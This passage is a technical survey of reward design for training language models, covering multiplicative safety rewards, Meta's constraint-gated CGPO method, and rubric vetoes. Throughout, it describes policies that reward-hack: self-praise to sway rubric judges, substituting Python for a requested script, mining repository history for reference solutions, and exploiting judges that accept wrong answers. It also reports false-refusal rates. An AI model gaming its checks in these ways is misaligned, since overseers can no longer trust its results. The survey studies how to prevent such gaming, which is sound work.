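OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that all the GPT-5 models had safe-completion training. It credits this training for the fast, non-reasoning model's significant gains over GPT-4o on illicit prompts. The same model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, although OpenAI's researchers judged the failures in the second category low in severity.

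In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* described the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, still used the term, reporting a "safe completion rate" as its main measure of model safety. This is the rate at which neither the response nor the model's actions break policy, whereas the 2025 reward looked only at the final response. OpenAI reports unnecessary refusals separately. On biology prompts, Astra responded safely to 97.0% of dual-use prompts, up from 91.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but avoided refusing 97.8% of benign ones, down from 98.9%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from October, keeps the same headings for a newer model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

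So OpenAI has kept the aim and the name. The Astra card gives no reward formula in its accounts of safe completions and biological safety training, and it is unclear from them whether the reward is still $h \cdot s$.

### Adding logarithms

A year before GPT-5, researchers at Google and the University of Chicago had reached a product from a different direction. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, started from ordinary reward models, whose raw scores have no natural zero and so cannot sensibly be multiplied. Their solution was to compare each response with a reference response to the same prompt. Under the standard model of preferences, the probability that an annotator prefers response $y$ to the reference on quality $i$ is

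$$p_i = \sigma\big(r_i(y) - r_i^{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Wang and colleagues call a response "good" on a quality if an annotator would prefer it to the reference, so $p_i$ is the probability that it is good. They take the logarithm of each probability and add:

$$u(y) = \sum_i \log p_i = \log \prod_i p_i$$

The sum of the logs is the log of the product, so the rule acts like a logical "and" even though it adds terms. If the judgements of different qualities are independent for a given prompt and response, the product is the probability that the response is good on every quality.

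The logarithm comes from the KL penalty. The policy that best balances a reward $u$ against a penalty of strength $\beta$ gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{u(y)/\beta}$. Substituting the formula for $u$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) \Big(\prod_i p_i\Big)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, this is the distribution that results from sampling from the starting model and keeping each response with a probability equal to its chance of being good on everything. A response with no chance of being safe gets zero probability. If the reward is the product itself, as in OpenAI's formula, a response with zero reward keeps some probability under the same kind of penalty. Its odds relative to a perfect response shrink by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. Best-of-n selection would treat the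 product and its logarithm identically, since taking a logarithm does not change the order.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with the raw sum by comparing two responses. One has a 0.9 chance of being good on each of two qualities, while the other has a 0.45 chance on the first and 0.99 on the second. Their raw scores, measured from the reference, add up to 4.39 for both responses, so the raw sum doesn't distinguish between them. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81 and 0.45, and with $\beta = 1$ the log version makes the balanced response 1.8 times as likely relative to the other.

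The raw sum also gives large rewards for improvements that hardly matter. Raising the chance of being good from 0.99 to 0.999 makes a response ten times as likely under the raw score, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one. A learned reward model probably cannot distinguish two such responses, so a large reward for the difference encourages reward hacking.

To test the rule, Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless, using reward models built from Anthropic's public preference data. The baseline was a weighted sum of the raw scores. They tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best, so this is a stronger comparison with addition than OpenAI's. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities.

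The transformed sum won more often than the weighted sum, both in best-of-k selection with up to 191 samples and in reinforcement learning with PPO. It was ahead even when the policy had moved little from its starting point. Wang and colleagues attribute this lead to the "and" effect, since reward hacking is rare at that stage. As the policy moved further and exploited the reward models, the weighted sum got worse and the gap became large. In separate runs with one reward at a time, policies trained on the transformed reward relied less on two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional.

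There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, winning required a good score on both qualities, so a rule designed to reward having both should do well. A developer who would accept a little less of one quality for much more of the other might measure success differently. Second, the comparison changed two things at once. The baseline added unbounded scores, whereas the transformed reward both favours responses with both qualities and levels off once a response is good. Levelling off alone would fix the example above, because adding the probabilities gives 1.8 for the balanced response and 1.44 for the other. Wang and colleagues ran their ablations on helpfulness alone, so they could not separate the two effects.

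### Where products let failures through

A product rules out trading safety for a higher score elsewhere only when the safety score is zero, so a borderline answer can still win. If the full answer in the earlier table had a safety score of 0.7, its product would be 0.7, which beats the safe partial answer's 0.6. Squaring the safety score would reverse the order, since $0.7^2 = 0.49$, but a full answer with a safety score of 0.8 would still win, since $0.8^2 = 0.64$. Only a cutoff rules out such trades entirely, but it brings back the jump in reward at the threshold.

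Calibration matters for the same reason. If a safety model rarely scores even plainly dangerous text below 0.3, a full unsafe answer can earn 0.3 and beat a bare refusal with 0.1. This is a real risk, since Llama 2's safety model scored 45% of unsafe responses above 0.15. Adding 0.3 to every safety score can change the ranking under a product but not under a sum, while multiplying every safety score by 0.3 can change the ranking under a sum but not under a product. A developer using a product therefore mainly has to set the zero point of the safety scale correctly. The range of scores also matters, because if nearly all safety scores fall between 0.9 and 1, the product mostly reflects helpfulness.

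In Wang and colleagues' version, the reference response sets the zero point and also replaces the weights. If the reference for one quality is low, the reward for that quality levels off early and training concentrates on the other. When training for harmlessness alone, they used stock refusals as the reference. When training for helpfulness alone, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. Using one fixed reference value for all prompts did worse than leaving the reward untransformed. Multiplying the scores also assumes that the qualities are independent. If a response has a 0.5 chance of being good on each of two qualities, the formula gives a 0.25 chance of being good on both, but the true chance could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. It would be 0 if the readers who find the response helpful are the same ones who find it harmful.

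Each added factor makes the reward harsher. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) trains a safety classifier to describe the user's intent and label the text. The reward is the product of four scores, for format, label, length and the intent description. A wrong label rightly earns zero, but a stray blank line at the end halves the reward, and so does a description of the wrong length. With a correct label and an intent score of 0.8, a response with both faults earns 0.2, while one with neither earns 0.8. If each of four checks wrongly gave zero to 5% of good responses, and the errors were independent, about 19% of good responses would earn nothing. The paper's claim that the product prevents reward hacking is too strong. The product only stops a high intent score from making up for a wrong label, and a policy can still learn to exploit the judge that gives that score.

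A product also penalises a failure only if one of its scores measures it. OpenAI's reward scores only the final response, so it does not penalise unsafe reasoning before a safe answer. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this by multiplying a safety score for the reasoning by a score for how early the model recognises that a request is harmful. If the model never recognises the harm, that part of the reward is zero.

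Multiplying scores can reward failure if the scores can be negative. Two scores of $-0.5$ multiply to $+0.25$, so failing twice earns a positive reward. A single negative score can also cause a problem. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) multiplies a judge's safety score by a format score, which is 1 if the output is coherent and has the right structure, and 0 otherwise. This works as long as the safety score cannot be negative. If a judge gave $-1$ for complying with a harmful request, the policy could raise its reward from $-1$ to 0 by writing gibberish.

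Keeping every score at or above zero avoids that problem, but a useless refusal with $h = 0$ then gets the same reward as a dangerous answer. The model can't learn which is worse from a group that contains only those two kinds of response. *SafeSearch* (2025), which studies models that search the web, separates them by giving unsafe answers a fixed negative score and scoring safe ones by how much help they offer within policy. This piecewise rule suits cases where an unsafe answer is worse than no answer.

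## Rule checks and model judges as hard constraints on training

When a reward multiplies scores, a response with a safety score of 0.7 still keeps 70% of its helpfulness score. A pass-or-fail check gives no partial credit. In September 2024, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues at Meta published *The Perfect Blend*, which describes a training method built on such checks, called Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO).

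The researchers wanted to correct reward-model mistakes that a simple program would catch. In one example, the task was to simplify $9 \cdot \frac{12}{7} \cdot \frac{-35}{36}$. Meta's reward model gave 4.75 to a response that lost the minus sign and answered 15, and 4.59 to one with the correct answer, −15. People miss such errors too. Xu and colleagues print two programs for testing whether a number is a perfect cube and label one of them high quality, but that program takes a square root instead of a cube root, so it wrongly rejects 27. Running it on a few numbers would have exposed the error.

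### The constrained problem

Let $\Sigma$ be the set of prompt–response pairs that meet every requirement. CGPO aims to solve

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big((x,y)\in\Sigma\big) \ge 1, \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \mathrm{KL}_{\max}$$

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the first condition requires every response to pass. The second limits how far the policy may drift from the starting model. Each training step works as follows:

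1. The policy writes $K$ responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. Every check runs on every response.
3. A response counts as violating if any check fails it. (The published pseudocode joins the verdicts with a logical "or", but the text makes clear that one failure is enough.)
4. The algorithm splits the responses into those that passed and those that failed.
5. The update makes high-scoring passing responses more likely. Two of the three versions of the update also make failing responses less likely.

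Raw reward-model scores for different prompts are not comparable, so Xu and colleagues use the same conversion as Wang and colleagues. They estimate the probability that a response $y$ is better than a baseline response $\bar y$ to the same prompt:

$$R_{\mathrm{calib}}(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\bar y)\big)$$

The baseline is either a good answer from existing training data or one that the starting model wrote before reinforcement learning began. Wang and colleagues add the logarithms of these probabilities, whereas CGPO gates the probability itself:

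$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_{\mathrm{calib}}(x,y) & \text{if } (x,y)\in\Sigma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the baseline for the fraction problem also scored 4.59, the wrong answer would have a calibrated score of 0.54 and the right one 0.50. After the check, the wrong answer would get a reward of 0 and the right one would keep its 0.50.

This reward is a product in which one factor is always 0 or 1, and maximising its average is a weaker goal than solving the original problem. A passing response always earns some reward, so a policy with perfect control over its output would never produce a failing one. Real policies have less control. Suppose a model can answer in an ambitious style that scores 0.9 and passes 60% of the time, or in a plain style that scores 0.5 and always passes. The average reward is 0.54 for the ambitious style and 0.50 for the plain one, so training favours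 the ambitious style, which the original problem would rule out because it breaks the constraint 40% of the time.

### Which checks apply to which prompts

Xu and colleagues call every check a judge, whether it is a program or a language model, and call the whole set a "mixture of judges". They sort the prompts into five tasks and give each task its own reward model, checks and training settings. These are the main checks for four of them:

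| Task | Reward model | Check | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Helpfulness | Does the response refuse a harmless request? | Fine-tuned model |
| General chat | Helpfulness | Does it agree with a known fact? | Llama 3 70B |
| Instruction following | Helpfulness | Does it obey precise instructions, such as "answer in two paragraphs"? | Rules for over 30 kinds of instruction |
| Maths | Helpfulness | Does the final answer match the known one? | Rule |
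| Code | Helpfulness | Does the program pass its unit tests? | Rule |
| Harmful requests | Safety | Does the response break safety standards? | Llama Guard 2 |

The fifth task is engagement, for which Meta trained a reward model to predict whether users would like a response.

Sorting the prompts keeps the checks from contradicting one another. If every check applied to every prompt, a refusal to help build a bomb would fail the refusal check and an answer would fail the safety check, so few responses could pass. The refusal check especially depends on the sorting because its only input is the response, so it can detect a refusal but not whether the request warranted one. As with the safety tag in Llama 2's rule, putting a prompt in the wrong category can lead to the wrong behaviour being rewarded.

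The model judges are also less exact than the rules. The factuality judge receives a question, the known answer and the model's response, and checks whether the response contains the facts in the known answer. A response that names the right president but makes three false claims about him could therefore pass. Xu and colleagues allow for this by training with more responses per prompt and a looser limit on drift for tasks with precise checks, and with fewer responses and a tighter limit for general chat.

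Model judges also require a lot of computing. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), hosting the judges that supplied the reward took 32 GPUs, as many as training the policy.

CGPO still combines tasks by addition, multiplying each task's update by a fixed weight and summing the results. A response to a maths question can no longer earn reward for being engaging, but the updates from the maths and engagement tasks still change the same model and can conflict.

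### Three ways to update the policy

Reinforcement learning usually enforces a constraint by subtracting a penalty for violations, scaled by a number called a Lagrange multiplier. Training raises the multiplier while violations are too common and lowers it when they are rare. This adds a second learning process to tune, and seven constraints could require seven multipliers. CGPO has no multipliers because a violating response loses its reward. Developers still have to choose the task weights, the drift limits and the number of responses per prompt.

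Xu and colleagues propose three optimisers, which differ in how they use the two groups of responses.

| Optimiser | What it learns from | If no response to a prompt passes |
|---|---|---|
| CRPG, a policy gradient | All responses | Every response gets the same negative weight |
| CODPO, based on DPO | One passing and one failing response | It skips the prompt |
| CRRAFT, based on fine-tuning with selected samples | The best passing response | It uses the baseline response if that passes, and otherwise skips the prompt |

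*Calibrated-Regularized Policy Gradient* (CRPG) weights each response by its reward minus the average reward in the batch. A failing response has zero reward, so it normally falls below the average and becomes less likely. A passing response with a poor score can fall below the average too. If all the responses to a hard prompt fail, they all get the same negative weight. Over many samples these updates cancel out, because a policy cannot make everything it writes less likely, so the prompt adds only noise to training.

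CRPG also turns the usual penalty for drifting into another factor in the product:

$$\tilde R(x,y) = \max\left\{1 - \frac{\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)}{\mathrm{KL}_{\max}},\ 0\right\} R(x,y)$$

The reward falls to half when the log ratio reaches half the limit, and to zero at the limit. A large enough reward can outweigh an ordinary KL penalty, but not a factor of zero. As a side effect, the formula gives a factor above 1 to a response that has become less likely than it was at the start.

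*Constrained Online Direct Preference Optimization* (CODPO) pairs the highest-scoring response that passed with the lowest-scoring one that failed for each prompt, and trains the policy to prefer the first. If every response passed, the lowest-scoring one is used as the rejected response. The most worrying failures are those the reward model scores highly, such as the wrong answer that scored 4.75, but CODPO uses such a response only if no lower-scoring response failed.

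*Calibrated-Regularized Reward Ranking Finetuning* (CRRAFT) discards every response that fails a check or drifts past the limit. It then fine-tunes the policy only on the highest-scoring response that remains, giving more weight to responses with higher calibrated scores.

### Results against PPO and DPO

Meta tested the method on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.0. The researchers fine-tuned it on example responses, warmed it up with 3,000 steps of DPO, and then ran CGPO. They compared the results with longer DPO training and with PPO, the policy-gradient method used to train Llama 2-Chat.

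| Test (%) | DPO | PPO | CRPG | CRRAFT | CODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval-2, chat | 16.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 43.2 | 18.1 |
| Arena-Hard, difficult user prompts | 18.3 | 24.3 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 16.8 |
| IFEval, precise instructions | 79 | 81 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| MATH, competition maths | 45 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 46 |
| HumanEval, code, no examples in prompt | 59 | 0.6 | 76 | 70 | 57 |
| HumanEval, four examples in prompt | 70 | 66 | 71 | 68 | 67 |
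| Safety violations (lower is better) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| False refusals (lower is better) | 17 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 24 |

The paper's abstract reports gains over PPO of 7.4% on AlpacaEval-2, 12.5% on Arena-Hard and 5% on HumanEval. The Arena-Hard figure matches CRRAFT's lead over PPO in percentage points, and the HumanEval figure matches CRPG's lead with four examples in the prompt. The AlpacaEval-2 figure matches neither optimiser's lead, as CRRAFT beats PPO by 18.4 points and CRPG beats it by 1.1. No single CGPO model achieved all the best results.

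CODPO used the same framework and did worse than PPO on both chat tests and on following precise instructions, so the checks do not guarantee an improvement. They also did not end the conflict between safety and over-refusal. CRPG had the fewest false refusals and the most safety violations, and CODPO the reverse. CRRAFT looks best on these two measures, with slightly fewer violations than PPO and the same rate of false refusals.

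PPO's collapse on code is the most striking result. With no examples in the prompt, it solved 0.6% of HumanEval problems and 0.2% of those in MBPP, a set of beginner programming tasks. Xu and colleagues attribute this to severe reward hacking. But given four examples, the same model solved 66% and 62%, so it could still program. The warm-up model, before reinforcement learning, also did much worse on HumanEval without examples, solving only 15% compared with 70% when given four. This suggests that much of the collapse lay in how the model presented its answers. Failing to give usable code without examples is still a serious problem, but the gap between 0.6% and 76% exaggerates the difference in programming skill.

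### Training without the checks

To find out how much the checks contributed, Xu and colleagues removed them all and trained for 600 steps again, keeping the CRPG optimiser and everything else the same. Scores on code without examples fell sharply after about 180 steps, much as they had under PPO. On maths, and on code with four examples, the model still improved, but considerably less than with the checks.

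This is good evidence that the checks prevented the collapse. It also suggests that they account for a substantial part of the gains in maths and code, though Xu and colleagues show the result only as curves and do not quantify that part. The experiment covers two maths and two coding benchmarks, so it does not show how much the checks contributed to the much larger gains in chat. The choice of optimiser clearly mattered a lot there, since CRRAFT beat CRPG by 17 points on AlpacaEval-2 although both used the checks.

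The checks also supply information: the maths check uses the correct answer and the code check runs the program, whereas the reward model can only estimate correctness. Removing the checks removes both this information and the gate. A developer could keep the information without the gate by adding the verdicts to the reward-model score as weighted terms. Meta did not report that comparison, so the experiment shows that the checks are useful, but not that a hard constraint is the best way to use them.

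### What the convergence theorem assumes

Xu and colleagues also state a theorem about CRPG. Under the theorem, the gap in reward between the current policy and the best one that always passes is at most on the order of $1/\mathrm{poly}(t)$ after $t$ updates, and so is the probability of a violation. Both therefore shrink towards zero as training continues. The theorem requires that the policy with the highest gated reward always passes. It also depends on "a few mild assumptions" that the paper does not list, and the paper includes no proof.

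Always passing a correctness check is a demanding requirement for difficult tasks. After training, the CRPG model answered only 48% of the MATH problems correctly. The limit on drift can also conflict with the requirement. If the starting model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a policy that always solves it must make correct answers a thousand times as likely, a log ratio of about 6.9. If the limit is lower than that, the factor in CRPG's reward would reach zero before the policy got there. The theorem covers a simpler update without this factor.

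The policy also has to produce passing responses before it can learn from them. If each response has a 1% chance of passing and the policy writes eight, all eight fail 92% of the time.

The most doubtful assumption is that the checks are right. The theorem concerns the set $\Sigma$ of responses that meet the requirements, but the algorithm uses only the set that the checks accept. Suppose a correct response to some prompt has a calibrated score of 0.5, and a wrong response that the check accepts has a score of 0.9. The policy with the highest reward gives the wrong response every time, even if the starting model would have written it only once in 10,000 attempts. The violation rate measured by the checks would fall to zero, while the true rate on that prompt would rise to 100%. Checks can also reject correct responses, and if a check rejects every good response to a prompt, the model has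 nothing to learn from on that prompt.

A judge's accuracy before training is a weak guide to how well it will work as a constraint. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark for following instructions over several turns, tested four judges on responses known to satisfy or break a stated constraint, and found that models can reliably tell the two apart. Those responses came from models that had not trained against the judges. A policy in training gets many attempts at each judge and is rewarded for whatever passes, including responses the judge wrongly accepts.

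The theorem guarantees little in practice, as Meta's own safety results show. The CRPG model broke safety standards on 5% of test prompts, compared with 3% for the warm-up model, even though its training included a safety check. This does not contradict the theorem, because the test used new prompts and a different classifier, and training was finite. Developers therefore need to measure violations separately.

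### Later uses

The software company Hugging Face soon added the combination rule to TRL, its open-source library for training language models, as AllTrueJudge, a name which was chosen in the discussion of the change, Hugging Face's *Mixture of judges* (2024). The contributor left out Meta's rule checks for maths and code as too specific to those tasks. The documentation for version 1.0 of the library still lists AllTrueJudge, in a module for experimental features.

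In *Think Smarter not Harder*, Yu, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2025) wanted a model to save its long reasoning for hard questions, so they capped the share of long responses across all prompts. CGPO cannot enforce this kind of constraint because it checks each response separately, and whether one long response is acceptable depends on how many others there are.

Yu and colleagues' example has an easy and a hard question, each with two short and two long responses. All the responses are correct except one short response to the hard question. At most half of the selected responses may be long. CGPO selects one of the top-scoring responses to each question and breaks ties at random, so it exceeds this cap a third of the time by picking two long responses. It may also pick a short response to the hard question, where long reasoning is more reliable. Yu and colleagues instead choose responses for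 the whole batch together by solving a small optimisation problem that includes the cap. This selects a long response for the hard question and a short one for the easy question. With about twice the original compute for answers, their method raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a 500-problem version of MATH by about 4 points.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*, used a looser version of CGPO. They trained models to check their own maths solutions and try again within a single response, and used CGPO to drop prompts for which no sample contained a correct solution or a correct check. Their appendix restates the constraint as a probability of passing above 0, whereas the original required it to be 1. The same Llama model's accuracy on the 500 MATH problems rose from 52.2% to 61.0%, but the self-correction training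 contributed to that gain, so it is weak evidence about the constraint's effect.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a variant of the mixture of judges and the CRRAFT optimiser, aiming to get more heart-shaped "Love" reactions from users while keeping the model helpful and safe. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for predicted Love reactions. In a live test with users of Meta's chatbot, the weights of 0.1 and 0.3 raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7% and 28%, respectively. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further with the higher weight.

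With too much weight on Love reactions, the model also began ending messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" A check that failed responses with needless farewells would have fit CGPO's approach. Han and colleagues instead balanced the objectives more carefully, which is the sort of tuning CGPO was supposed to reduce. Separate tasks keep one reward from offsetting another within a response, but developers still have to decide how much weight to give each task.

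Some recent training recipes use similar but simpler gates without the rest of CGPO. *RLAR* (2026), a system that selects rewards for different tasks, sets the reward to zero if the model fails to mark off its reasoning correctly. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trains on 14,000 synthetic prompts, each with two to six constraints that a Python program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. The reward is pass or fail. A response passes only if it satisfies every constraint, and no reward-model score ranks the responses that pass. A model that meets each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass 81% of the prompts with two constraints and 53% of those with six.

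## Vetoes that cancel the reward when a known fault is found

CGPO's checks mostly test whether a response does something required, such as giving the right answer or following an instruction. A veto cancels the reward when the response does something it must not do, and developers usually write one after seeing a policy raise its reward with some trick. Several recent vetoes protect rubric-based rewards.

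### One fault among twenty criteria

A *rubric* is a list of criteria that a judge marks one by one. The simplest rubric reward is the share of criteria that a response meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write weighted criteria in four categories: essential, important, optional, and "pitfall", which covers common mistakes.

Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria. A policy has found a trick that makes the judge mark 18 of them as met, while an honest answer meets 15. The developer adds a criterion against the trick. The trick answer now scores 18/21, or 0.86, which is still higher than the honest answer's 16/21, or 0.76. In a group with three of these honest answers, the trick answer gets a group advantage of +1.73. If failing the new criterion cancelled the whole reward, the trick answer's advantage would be −1.73.

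The extra criterion helps by breaking ties between otherwise equal responses, but it fails when the trick gains more on other criteria than it loses on this one. A heavier weight would also work, and here any weight above that of three ordinary criteria combined would be enough. However, the developer would have to know how much the trick gains, which can vary from prompt to prompt.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points to a related weakness. Each criterion earns a fixed share of the reward however hard it is to meet, so a policy can earn credit for the easy ones and miss the one that matters. The paper groups the criteria and gives credit for a group only if the response meets all of them. Other methods cancel more of the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets it to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, and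 does the same for repetition loops and mixed languages. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models on questions about images, a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for both the final answer and the positive criteria.

### Finding exploits and forbidding them

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, added a veto after the policy in their first training runs quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. They examined responses with unusually high rewards, sorted the tricks into types, and wrote a check for two faults: opening with praise for the user's question, and praising the response itself, for example in a closing note that calls it comprehensive. A response with either fault scores zero, whatever its other merits.

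Huang and colleagues report, without giving figures, that the check reduced the sudden jumps in reward that had made further training useless, so they could train for longer. Their whole training method, not the check alone, raised the finished model's scores by an average of 5.2 points across seven tests of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following.

A veto written once covers only the tricks seen so far. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, look for new ones throughout training. Before training starts, GPT-4.1 writes a good response to each prompt, called the *anchor*, with the rubric in view. Two other models check the anchors, and the researchers keep only prompts whose anchor both models accept. Each training step then works as follows:

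1. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and a judge scores them against the rubric.
2. The judge compares the highest-scoring response, which is the most likely to contain an exploit, with the anchor. It looks for exploits only among the criteria that the response met.
3. If the response met a criterion through a trick, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a "resist" criterion that forbids the trick.
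4. If the judge finds no trick, it adds or sharpens an ordinary criterion, based on the most important difference in quality between the response and the anchor.

In one case, the user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only a script, and the policy returned Python code. The judge added a resist criterion that required a broadcast script and ruled out a programming script. In another case, the policy mixed Chinese characters into its answer to an Arabic prompt, and the new criterion required Arabic only.

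Let $r(y)$ be the share of criteria that response $y$ meets, and let $s_k(y)$ be 1 if it meets resist criterion $k$ and 0 if it does not. The reward is

$$r_{\mathrm{veto}}(y) = r(y)\prod_{k \in \mathrm{Resist}} s_k(y)$$

If a response fails any resist criterion, its whole reward is zero. Meeting the resist criteria also adds a little to $r(y)$, but this hardly matters because every response that avoids the veto has met them all and gets the same addition.

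A new criterion takes effect only when its prompt comes up again. With 9,000 prompts and 96 per step, each prompt returns about every 94 steps, so a criterion added during the first pass of a 300-step run applies only about twice.

### What the veto adds to CARE

Li, Song and colleagues tested several versions on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a small open model. Arena-Hard-2.0 consists of difficult user prompts, while InfoBench and FollowBench test instruction following. The FollowBench column gives the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint.

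| Training reward | Arena-Hard-2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| Fixed rubric plus two general criteria against hacking | 2.4 | 82.0 | 64.9 |
| Resist criteria, averaged with the rest | 3.4 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| Resist criteria as vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| Resist criteria as vetoes, found without the anchor | 4.4 | 77.4 | 59.3 |
| New quality criteria only | 9.3 | 81.1 | 65.2 |
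| Full CARE | 10.7 | 83.9 | 68.5 |

Using the resist criteria as vetoes instead of averaging them improved all three scores. Both versions search for exploits in the same way, so the comparison is fairly clean. But the gains are only one or two points, and only full CARE has repeat runs with different random seeds. Two general criteria written before training did almost as well as the vetoes on InfoBench and slightly better on FollowBench. On Arena-Hard-2.0, most of CARE's improvement seems to come from the new quality criteria.

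The researchers also tracked how often a judge preferred the policy's responses to the anchors. With a fixed rubric, this win rate peaked around step 100 and then fell. With only new quality criteria, it peaked around step 200. It stayed fairly steady in both versions with resist criteria and an anchor, though it was lower in the one without vetoes. This suggests repairing the rubric accounts for much of the stability and the veto adds to it. Full CARE kept improving, from 24% at step 100 to 45% at step 300 in each of three repeat runs.

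### Removing reward without paying for good behaviour

Ban, Hsu and colleagues, in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, use a veto that cancels only part of the reward. They train image models, but the arithmetic would be the same for text. Their reward adds a preference score, learned from human votes, to scores from checklists. The checklist for what the image should contain averages 18 questions per prompt, so a fault listed there would again have little effect on the total.

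They first trained the image model FLUX.2-dev without a veto. They found two recurring faults in 205 failures: garbled or unrequested text, and a photographic look when the prompt requested another style. In a second training run, a judge checked for both. To check for the photographic look, the judge compared each image with one from the original model, since a single image may not show whether the style has drifted.

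Let $z$ be the preference score after standardisation, so that an average image scores 0. Let $v$ be 1 if the judge finds a fault that matters for the prompt, and 0 otherwise. The new preference score is

$$\bar z = z - v\max(z, 0)$$

A fault cancels a positive score but leaves a negative one unchanged. The examples below apply this rule and two alternatives to four images with invented scores.

| Image | Preference score | One-sided veto | Multiply by zero if faulty | Add 1 if not faulty |
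|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, clean | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Attractive, garbled text | +1.5 | 0 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Unattractive, clean | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| Unattractive, garbled text | −1.2 | −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |

Multiplying by zero has the usual problem of raising negative scores, so the unattractive garbled image goes from −1.2 to 0. CARE avoids this because its score is a share of criteria, which is never negative.

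Under the bonus, the attractive garbled image ties with the attractive clean one, because its higher preference score makes up for the missing bonus. Any image, however unattractive, can also earn the extra point by satisfying the judge, so a policy might learn to leave out signs, labels and anything else that could carry text. Under the veto, avoiding the fault only preserves a positive score that the image has earned for other reasons, and an unattractive image has no such score. Replacing the bonus with a fixed penalty of 1 for faulty images would change nothing, since training subtracts the group's mean reward.

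The one-sided veto is lenient in some cases. The attractive garbled image still scores above the unattractive clean one and keeps its checklist scores.

Ban and colleagues measured how often a judge preferred each trained model's images to those of the original model on 1,000 prompts. With their own preference model as the reward, the judge preferred the images from the model trained with the veto 63.5% of the time, and those from the model trained with the bonus 52.6% of the time. With PickScore, a public preference model, the figures were 57.1% and 41.9%. This is good evidence that these fault checks worked better as a veto than as a bonus, although each figure comes from a single run.

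The model trained without any fault checks won 64.2% and 58.1% of the time, slightly more than the model with the veto, so the results are not evidence that the checks were needed. The veto may still have affected the fault it targeted, since clean text accounted for 9% of that model's wins, compared with 3% for the model without it. Averaging the weights of the two models gave the best result, a 66.0% win rate with the researchers' own preference model.

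### A judge for code that has passed its tests

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a veto in the training of a large open-weight model built for coding. A policy can pass a task's tests without doing the work, for example by finding the reference solution in the project's history. Reflection removed later changes from that history and ran the tests in a separate environment so the policy could not tamper with them directly. A judge inspected passing submissions, along with the tests, for evidence of reward hacking. If it found a successful hack, the submission got zero reward.

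A favorable verdict from the judge lets a submission that passed the tests keep its reward, but it cannot raise that reward or make up for failed tests. As Reflection describes it, the judge checks for hacking in general, which is a broader task than the image checks.

Reflection also removed tasks when new hacks appeared in training. For command-line tasks, an adversarial agent with a list of known hacks tried to get full reward for incorrect or incomplete work, and Reflection dropped every task where the agent succeeded. These measures make it hard to tell how much the judge contributed, and Reflection's account gives no error rates for the judge and no comparison with training without it.

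### Unlisted faults, longer lists and false alarms

A veto written for one trick does not stop others. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, find that stronger verification does not prevent hacking if the rubric leaves some ways of failing unspecified. In the CARE experiments, the two general criteria against hacking helped for a while, but the win rate began to fall after about step 220. CARE can respond to new tricks only if its judge recognises them, and the search makes each training step 41% longer.

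Adding a criterion for every new trick can also make a rubric worse. Li, Song and colleagues argue that as the list grows, the judge becomes less accurate and criteria start to conflict, which is why CARE can rewrite a flawed criterion. Online Rubrics, an earlier method that only adds criteria, scored 79.0 on InfoBench, below the fixed rubric's 81.2. But Online Rubrics also lacks an anchor, so its lower score may not be due to the longer list.

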